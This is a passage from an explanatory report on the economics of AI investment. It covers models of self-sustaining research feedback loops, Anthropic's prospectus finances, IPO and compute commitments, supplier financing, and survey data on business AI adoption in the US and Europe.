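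Uncertainty also slows investment. In the basic version of the model, the decision-maker knows exactly how much compute full automation requires. In an optional version, the decision-maker is unsure. Potlogea and Ho, for example, give a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Progress up to that point looks the same whether or not the limit exists, so the decision-maker cannot resolve the doubt through experience and invests less.

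Even so, the best level of AI investment in the model is far higher than what anyone has invested. In the default simulation, it was $25 trillion for 2025, about 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest ever announced, had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho then assumed that the decision-maker counted only a tenth of the effect of research spending, as a company might if its rivals could copy its discoveries. This barely changed the best level for 2025. Adding the 50% chance of a limit on automation lowered it to about 15% of world output, or nearly $16 trillion.

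Potlogea and Ho do not fully understand the remaining gap, and mention regulation, taxes and the difficulty of automating physical work as possible reasons. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. But the model's default simulation had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive". A model that overestimates growth will also overestimate how much investment is worthwhile.

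A more basic problem is that the model has no investors, only a single planner who controls the whole economy and tries to maximize a typical household's consumption over time. Unlike an investor, who counts only what the company can keep, the planner counts every benefit of AI, including lower prices and better products. The planner also has no rivals, so the model leaves out competition, a major reason for spending more.

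Epoch acknowledges both omissions, and says it chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition. The model is therefore better evidence about whether wider automation could make more AI investment worthwhile for society than about whether companies would make that investment. Its growth results are fairly robust within the model. Even with undervalued research, workers who cannot change jobs and uncertainty about automation, the simulated economy grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. However, Potlogea and Ho note that critics think the model could overstate growth, because it ignores the slow spread of technology and the need for robots, or understate it, because it ignores the possibility that AI will speed up research outside computing.

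### When the loop sustains its own acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong each link in the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating, rather than simulating the whole economy.

The strength of each link in these models is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more training compute raises an AI's capabilities by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a chain of links is the product of their elasticities. If 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% better capabilities speed up the search for new algorithms by 0.4%, then 1% better algorithms speed up that search by 0.2%.

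In this model, acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Growth is steady when the combined strength of the loops is exactly 1, speeds up when it is above 1, and gradually slows when it is below 1 unless something outside the loops sustains it.

The method comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which studies how research in one area helps research in others. It distinguishes a technological loop, in which better technology speeds up research, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Together, these loops can overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a "singularity",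 in which growth rises without limit. Basil Halperin worked on both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to an AI industry that reinvests part of the output it generates. Their condition involves eight elasticities, shown here with simpler symbols and invented example values.

| Symbol | What responds | To what | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
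| s | Speed of algorithmic progress | Current level of algorithms | 0.2 |
| r | Speed of algorithmic progress | AI capabilities | 0.4 |
| x | Speed of algorithmic progress | Compute for experiments | 0.3 |
| k | Speed of algorithmic progress | Compute for running AI in research (inference compute) | 0.1 |
| a | AI capabilities | Level of algorithms | 0.5 |
| t | AI capabilities | Training compute | 0.5 |
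| d | AI capabilities | Data | 0.2 |
| y | Output | AI capabilities | 0.3 or 0.9 |

Acceleration is self-sustaining if

r·a/(1 − s) + y·(t + d) + y·a·(x + k)/(1 − s) > 1

The first term is the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. It does not involve customers. In the second term, more capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data. In the third, the output instead pays for compute that researchers use to find better algorithms. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The condition assumes that neither this effect nor the second term can sustain acceleration by itself.

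| Channel | Output responds by 0.3 | Output responds by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output pays for training compute and data | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Output pays for research compute | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Total | 0.535 | 1.105 |

The total reaches 1 when y is about 0.79. Above that point, for example when y is 0.9, growth keeps accelerating on its own. When y is 0.3, the total is well below 1 and progress gradually slows without outside help.

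Wider use is one way to raise y. Suppose that sectors producing a third of the economy's output use AI, and that a 1% improvement in AI raises their output by 0.9%. Total output then rises by 0.3%. If the rest of the economy used AI just as effectively, the same improvement would raise total output by 0.9%. In this example, wider use makes the loop accelerate instead of fade, without any change in the technology itself.

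Wider use can increase investment under a much weaker condition than self-sustaining acceleration requires. As long as y is above zero, better AI raises output and leaves more money to invest, so investment can grow for a long time even if the stronger condition isn't met.

### Revenue, budgets and hope

Output can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within companies. A company with a better model sells more and can afford more chips, even if the effect on GDP is too small to notice.

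A company's revenue can respond much more strongly to better AI than GDP does, because the company can take customers from its rivals. Those rivals then have less to invest, so the feedback loop between revenue and investment may be weaker for the industry than for its most successful company. A single company can also buy more chips without greatly affecting their price, but if all companies buy more at once, they face the adjustment costs in Epoch's model.

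The example also assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output. If 1% more output led to only 0.5% more spending, the total in the more favorable case would fall from 1.105 to about 0.68, and acceleration would no longer sustain itself. If investors were instead so encouraged that 1% more output led them to spend 3% more, the total would be 1.105 even with y at 0.3. In the short run, enthusiastic investors can therefore have the same effect as tripling the economy's response to AI.

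Cunningham and colleagues point out that the labs' budgets come largely from investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They suggest that output could also be read as a lab's available budget, in which case y would measure how much more money the lab can raise or earn when its AI models improve. Capabilities and investment could therefore both rise rapidly with very few customers, so such a rise is weak evidence that wider use is paying for the research.

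But AI investment cannot keep growing forever on hopes of future returns if output does not grow too. If AI spending began at 1% of GDP and tripled every year while the economy stood still, it would reach 81% of GDP after four years. One of the main arguments Cunningham and colleagues list against a lasting acceleration is that AI research may "run out of GDP" if productivity does not grow fast enough to support it. Investors would probably want to start recouping their money long before then.

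### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated only the core loop, in which AI improves algorithms. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The example uses a different scale, so its individual elasticities cannot be compared with theirs, but the strength of the whole loop can.

On that index, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources labs devote to research have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, an extra 4.5 points must double the labs' effective research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

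The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

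These numbers are very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the return on each point is rising. The threshold could also have moved. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, more effort is needed for the same progress, and the threshold is above 15%.

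If the 9% estimate is right, the core loop has a strength of about 0.56, and the economic channels would have to supply the other 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how strongly GDP responds to better AI, and they leave the estimate for the full loop to future work. The response may be modest, since nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in a survey they cite said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also cite consumer research suggesting that chatbots are worth considerably more to users than companies earn from them, which is encouraging for the economy but less so for labs that need money for chips.

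### Why the economic channels are slower

The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how quickly. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the core loop partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A lab can put a better algorithm to use within days. Higher output leads to better AI only after customers change how they work, companies earn and invest the money, and suppliers build chip factories and data centers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that loops other than algorithmic progress may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for AI that improves its own algorithms.

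Local opposition can add to the delay. According to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues, protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute remains important, even small obstacles to selling AI would slow revenue and the next round of investment.

Investors can shorten part of this process by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, but they cannot speed up factory construction, and they may misjudge how quickly customers will adopt AI. Because the economic channels are slow, investors' expectations matter more and are harder to check.

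The loops could also speed up for a while and then weaken. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, improving it can at most double its speed. AI might quickly make all such improvements and then be held back by parts of the research it cannot do. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts".

### Gains confined to narrow tasks

Wider use depends on AI getting better at the work the rest of the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, but much more slowly at running a warehouse or negotiating a contract.

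In the example, narrow progress could keep r high while y stayed low. If y were zero, only the core loop would remain, with a strength of 0.25. Even if the core loop were strong enough to sustain itself, algorithms could improve at an accelerating pace without economic growth accelerating too. Each further improvement in algorithms might add less to the broad capabilities, perhaps because good data on messier kinds of work are scarce.

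A lab in this position could still make a lot of money. Programming is a large market, and a breakthrough in chemistry could be worth billions. But once most programmers had bought the product, further sales would have to come from other kinds of work, and AI's progress in its strongest areas would be a poor predictor of how much more customers would spend.

Progress in a few fields could also spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either could quickly make AI useful for work that has little training data. An investor might therefore reasonably fund progress in programming and mathematics even if most other sectors had barely begun to use AI.

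## What company accounts show about the money

Whether AI sales pay for further AI research is partly an accounting question. For years outsiders could barely examine it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not report Google DeepMind as a separate business. That changed with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus describing its finances and risks that the company had to file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later.

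### Revenue, fundraising and capital expenditure

The amounts in this table are in billions of dollars. Capital expenditure is the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

| Year | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | Large fundraising rounds | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | Anthropic 0.6 | about 150 |
| 2023 | under 0.1 | about 1 | OpenAI about 10, Anthropic 2 | about 150 |
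| 2024 | 0.39 | 3.7 | OpenAI 6.6 | about 250 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | over 12 (forecast) | OpenAI 40, Anthropic 16.5 | about 410 |
| 2026 | 33.2 (to September) | not public | Anthropic 65 in May, 105 in November | up to 740 (planned) |

Some of these figures are much firmer than others. Anthropic's revenue from 2024 onward comes from its prospectus, while the labs' revenue for 2022 and 2023 is a rough estimate from press reports. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025) gives OpenAI's revenue for 2024 and its forecast for 2025. The fundraising column lists only some of the largest rounds. The 2025 capital expenditure figure comes from Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 plans come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Earlier capital expenditure figures are rounded from the four companies' own results.

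In 2025 the two labs together sold roughly $17 billion of AI, about 4% of what the four technology companies spent on lasting assets. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because these companies also build data centers for their own products and for other cloud customers, and a data center operates for many years. Still, the labs' customers cannot have paid for most of the construction. The technology companies paid for much of the early construction with past profits from advertising, online shopping and software, most of which had little to do with AGI research.

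### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's revenue was about $386 million in 2024. It grew twelvefold in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and then grew even faster. The next table is also in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the second and third quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | −42 |
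| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net result also includes gains and losses on financing, which is why Anthropic reported its largest net loss in its only quarter with an operating profit.

Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its value then rises fivefold, the lender can claim shares worth $5 billion. The company therefore records a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, although it has paid out no cash. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), such changes in value made up $94.3 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first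 nine months of 2026. Existing shareholders do lose something, since they end up owning a smaller part of the company. But the loss mostly reflects a rise in what investors expected from Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to what the company spent.

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, then shrank to $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Compute is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $1.59 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and 57 cents in the first nine months of 2026.

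Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, partly because demand exceeded the computing capacity it had booked. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). To meet the extra demand, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A donation-matching program added a $2 billion non-cash charge. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected the company to be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses.

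Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, a profit of $4.1 billion for the nine months. This measure leaves out share-based pay, a major cost for a company that pays its researchers largely in equity.

### OpenAI beside it

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $1 billion, according to Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI's valuation for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

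The two companies also planned to depend on investors for different lengths of time. *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (The Decoder, 2025) describes their forecasts from late 2025. OpenAI expected to lose $47 billion in 2028 on revenue of at least $100 billion, and to become profitable only around 2030, when it hoped for $200 billion in revenue. Anthropic had earlier spent almost twice as much on servers for its paying customers as those customers paid it, but by 2028 it expected to keep 77 cents of each dollar of revenue after server costs.

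OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June 2026, so its results for the year are not public. Microsoft's accounts, however, allow an estimate of OpenAI's earlier losses. Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, reported that those losses reduced its own net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. If Microsoft recorded its share in proportion to that stake, OpenAI lost around $11 billion that quarter.

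### The $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts that it cannot pay for at its current size. By early November 2026, it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The largest commitments are about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also expects to spend at least $125 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, under agreements not firm enough to count in the total.

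Anthropic has to pay about $70 billion within a year. That is nearly twice the annual rate of its compute spending in the third quarter, when it spent almost $10 billion. It has to pay about $447 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year, and the other half after that.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. It can cancel its SpaceX contract from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, while its agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. The possibility of cancellation is one reason published totals differ so much. Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay whatever happens, and said that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total.

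The $417 billion in commitments equaled almost 13 years of revenue at the sales pace of the first half of 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, and at that rate the commitments equaled about five years of revenue. Whether they look reckless or sensible depends almost entirely on how fast sales grow.

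### The share offering

Anthropic sold its shares in November for $83 each, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), but raised both the number and the price because demand was strong. Of the 980 million shares sold, 956 million were new and brought the company about $79.4 billion. Existing owners sold the rest for about $2 billion. They could have sold far more if they had mainly wanted to cash out, although rules and agreements often limit how much insiders can sell at a listing.

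Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's proceeds from both sales at $104.8 billion after fees. The company plans to spend the money on operating costs, compute, hiring, taxes related to employees' stock awards, and general purposes.

Public shareholders got very little control for their money. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who bought shares anyway either expected a good return without control or believed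 the founders would run the company well.

### Who supplies the money

A private lab like Anthropic first raises money from venture funds, which buy stakes in many young companies and expect a few big successes to pay for the failures. Anthropic's funding rounds soon became too large for venture funds alone. When it raised $13 billion in September 2025, the investors included Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds and a Canadian teachers' pension plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Anthropic had sought $5 billion. Sovereign wealth and pension funds invest on behalf of citizens and retirees, many of whom have probably never thought about AGI.

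Cloud companies and chipmakers are the other large backers. By late 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. In the November sale, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares. AMD bought $2.5 billion, the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million, and Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron bought $1 billion each. Google's and AMD's purchases counted toward investments they had already promised.

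Lenders receive fixed interest however well a lab does, so unlike shareholders, they care mostly about whether it can pay and what they could seize if it can't. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to borrow about $35.5 billion for chips through leases that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom would support the safer notes by guaranteeing part of the equipment's remaining value. Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

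When an AI company lists on a stock exchange, it can raise money from people who have made no decision about AI. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would account for about 28% of the shares in Anthropic's offering. These funds buy whatever enters the index they track, so their purchases are not evidence that anyone thinks AGI is near.

### Why suppliers invest in their customers

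A company that sells chips or cloud computing has more to gain from investing in a lab than an ordinary shareholder does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If the chipmaker keeps 60% of those sales as profit, it gets $6 billion back and still owns the shares. It breaks even if the shares turn out to be worth $4 billion, while an investor who put in the same amount but has nothing to sell needs them to be worth $10 billion. Suppliers can therefore pay a price for shares that other investors would find too high.

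This works only if the chipmaker has chips to spare and the lab would not have bought them otherwise. When every buyer is short of compute, as in 2026, a supplier could sell the same chips to somebody else, so it gains much less by financing a customer. Its motive is then more likely to be securing orders for later years, when compute may be plentiful. Google's $10 billion purchase looks small beside the $121 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Google.

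A stake in a lab also protects a supplier if labs end up capturing most of the profits from AI, and it can raise the supplier's reported earnings long before then. In the third quarter of 2025, without selling any shares, Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake, and Alphabet recorded $10.7 billion on holdings that included Anthropic.

Control seems to be a minor motive. The suppliers in the November sale received a class of stock that generally carries no votes.

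Critics call these arrangements circular because one company's investment returns to it as revenue, which makes both businesses look stronger. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and the promised orders would never arrive. A supplier that also owns shares in its customer would lose sales, and its shares would lose value.

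A substantial part of the financing is circular, but far from all of it. The seven suppliers provided 24% of the money in the two November sales, and public investors provided the rest. It is harder to tell how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its backers, because Google and Amazon resell its models as well as supplying it and owning part of it, and Anthropic has not named its largest customers.

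### Faster research as a business plan

Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. A company that earns most of its revenue from its newest models has a strong incentive to pay for tools that shorten research, and its own models are an obvious choice.

AI models already do much of the routine work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short snippets were followed by agents that edited whole files, and then by today's agents, which run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The last step, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", would be agents that build and train the next models themselves. thezvi reads the prospectus as making this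 the core of the business plan.

One weakness of the commercial argument is that a company can keep up with its rivals without fully automating its research, as long as they haven't fully automated theirs. Anthropic needs to be no slower than OpenAI and Google, and if all three speed up equally, none gains an advantage. Each still loses by holding back alone, as in the contest described earlier, so the need to automate comes from competition rather than from customers asking for self-improving AI.

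The financial results also don't prove that AI has sped up research by much. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, but strong demand alone could have caused that. The share of code that Claude writes measures volume, so it is weak evidence that the ideas behind the code are being developed faster.

In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that the practice it depends on could spread flaws in today's models to later ones, and that these flaws could compound in ways that are hard to detect (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). It adds that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterward. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

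Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings may not reflect what executives fear most. But Anthropic had no legal need to present faster research as essential to its business, and it evidently expected investors to find that attractive.

### Past revenue or expected revenue

Anthropic's early money came mainly from investors. It had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, when it had hardly any sales. In 2025 its revenue covered 36% of its operating expenses, and investors covered the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue covered 96%.

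Anthropic's cash reserves show the same change. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, its cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion to $131.7 billion. According to thezvi, operations contributed $3.9 billion, so investors must have supplied nearly all the rest. Between June and September, Anthropic raised no more money, leaving the total since its founding at $141.1 billion, but its reserves rose slightly to $131.9 billion. It therefore did not draw on its investors' money in the third quarter. Interest helped, since the reserves had earned more than $1 billion in the first half of the year.

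Anthropic's revenue from customers now roughly covers its current operations, but its expansion still depends on revenue it expects to earn. It does not need another $105 billion on top of $132 billion in reserves to pay its current bills. Together, the two sums would cover only about half of what it has promised to pay by the end of 2030.

Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of its capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between March and September 2025, when its run rate was $5 billion or less. By the time the chips were in use, the run rate had reached about $70 billion, and even the optimistic orders of 2025 were too small. The same delay would leave Anthropic with too much compute if growth suddenly stopped.

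Investors revise their revenue expectations as sales come in, though, so those expectations are not pure speculation. The next table compares Anthropic's valuations with its run rate at about the same time, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 61.5 | 2 | 31 |
| September 2025 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
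| November 2026 | 1,500 | 81 | 19 |

In 20 months the valuation rose about 24-fold and the run rate about 40-fold. Investors paid less for each dollar of sales in 2026 than in 2025, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone. Sales seem to have attracted investment. But investment also bought the compute that made the sales possible, so sales and investment would have risen together even if investors had ignored revenue.

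The third quarter provides clearer evidence that use leads to investment. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it bought $5 billion of compute at prices it would rather not have paid. At least within one company, this is the link from use to spending that the economic models assume.

### Has spending outrun earnings?

People who doubt that AI will repay its costs can point to the technology giants as well as the labs. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. But the construction has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their businesses generate.

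A profitable company can have negative free cash flow for years while it builds something valuable. But Alphabet and Meta can no longer pay for all their data centers out of current advertising income. They must use savings, borrow or sell shares, and both have been seeking fresh funding. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, these companies will have to build more slowly, and the labs that rent their compute will be affected. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that some investors had already become more cautious before Anthropic's listing, cutting their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances.

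Revenue growth is the best reply. In late 2025 Anthropic aimed for $15.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and up to $70 billion in 2028. It earned more than $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $71 billion, already above the top of its 2028 target. Quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 47%, but in October, the first month after the filing period, the run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%. Growth of 14% a month compounds to about 48% a quarter, so growth did not slow further that month.

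Growth this fast cannot last long. Another two years at 47% a quarter would multiply Anthropic's revenue by about 22, to roughly $1.5 trillion a year. Anthropic needs far less than that to meet its commitments, which average $105 billion a year through 2030, but it does need to grow somewhat further, keep its prices from collapsing, and keep its customers.

Keeping those customers could be difficult. Five of them provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* emphasizes that many customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying at any time. If the five still provide a quarter of sales, losing all of them would cut the run rate by about $20 billion, or two months of growth at October's pace. Anthropic could survive that while it is growing fast, but the loss would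 be far more dangerous in a downturn, because the company would still owe most of the money for its compute.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Its total revenue grew about 13-fold over the year. If the two figures cover comparable periods, customers who were already buying in 2025 account for roughly 70% of today's revenue.

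Most of the growth would then come from companies using AI more heavily, and less from new customers. HeadTopics attributes much of the demand to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, claims that AI has produced no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology sector. Anthropic's revenue is consistent with this claim, since it could grow enormously from sales to programmers alone.

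### What the figures leave open about motive

A share purchase looks the same in the accounts whatever the buyer's reason. Nvidia may have bought Anthropic's stock because it expects the price to rise, because it wants to sell more chips, or because it fears that Anthropic will come to rely on chips from Google and Amazon. It could have had all three reasons, and may never have had to decide which mattered most.

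Executives' motives are also hard to infer. Anthropic's heavy spending on capabilities is consistent both with wanting profits and with believing that safety research requires the most capable models. The donation-matching program costs real money, but people can be generous with shares that have risen enormously in value and still want to be rich. Anthropic did not disclose in its prospectus how much it has spent on safety research, and even that figure would be hard to interpret, because safer products can also sell better.

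Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety concerns and calling even a 10% risk of human extinction from AI "unacceptable". Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI was waiting to see how the market received Anthropic. Either reason could explain the postponement, so the postponement alone doesn't show whether safety or market timing motivated it.

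## Adoption data by sector

Anthropic's customers spend far more than they did a year ago, but programmers and their employers could account for most of the increase. If the spread of AI into banks, hospitals and shops is also attracting investment, these sectors should be paying for AI. Statistical agencies in the United States and Europe have tracked the spread for several years, but they mostly count users and know much less about what those users pay.

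### What counts as a user

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The full sample has 1.2 million businesses, and each one receives the survey every 12 weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In the two weeks to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of businesses with employees said they had used AI, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the results.

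These figures are hard to compare with those of earlier years because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share reporting use rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Some of that increase may be real, but the new wording probably explains most of it. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the change raised reported use by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. A factory that uses AI only for its invoices, for example, would be counted under the new question but not the old one.

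Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording but reports that a Census economist opposed it because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The overall adoption rate barely changed, and was 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1.

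Other surveys produce much higher totals. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. In November, about 41% of American workers said they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for work, and a survey of executives found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes the differences mainly to what each survey counts. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If all of these companies and no others used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56% when counting the employees who work at them.

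Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Census Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026, and the share rises from 18% to only 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed executives, nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI.

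European statistical offices leave out the smallest firms and ask about particular technologies, such as speech recognition and text analysis. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. For Germany, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the national statistical office, Destatis, puts the share at 37%, up from 26% a year earlier. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from Bitkom, an association of digital businesses, puts it at 57%. The mix of companies surveyed can greatly affect the result, because 73% of large German companies use AI but only 33% of small ones do.

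| Respondents | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% |
| US workers | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US executives, weighted by employment | Any use of AI by the firm | November 2025 | 78% |
| Executives in four countries | Active use of AI by the firm | Published early 2026 | 69% |
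| EU businesses with at least 10 employees | AI technologies such as speech recognition | 2025 | 20% |
| German businesses with at least 10 employees | AI technologies such as speech recognition | 2026 | 37% |

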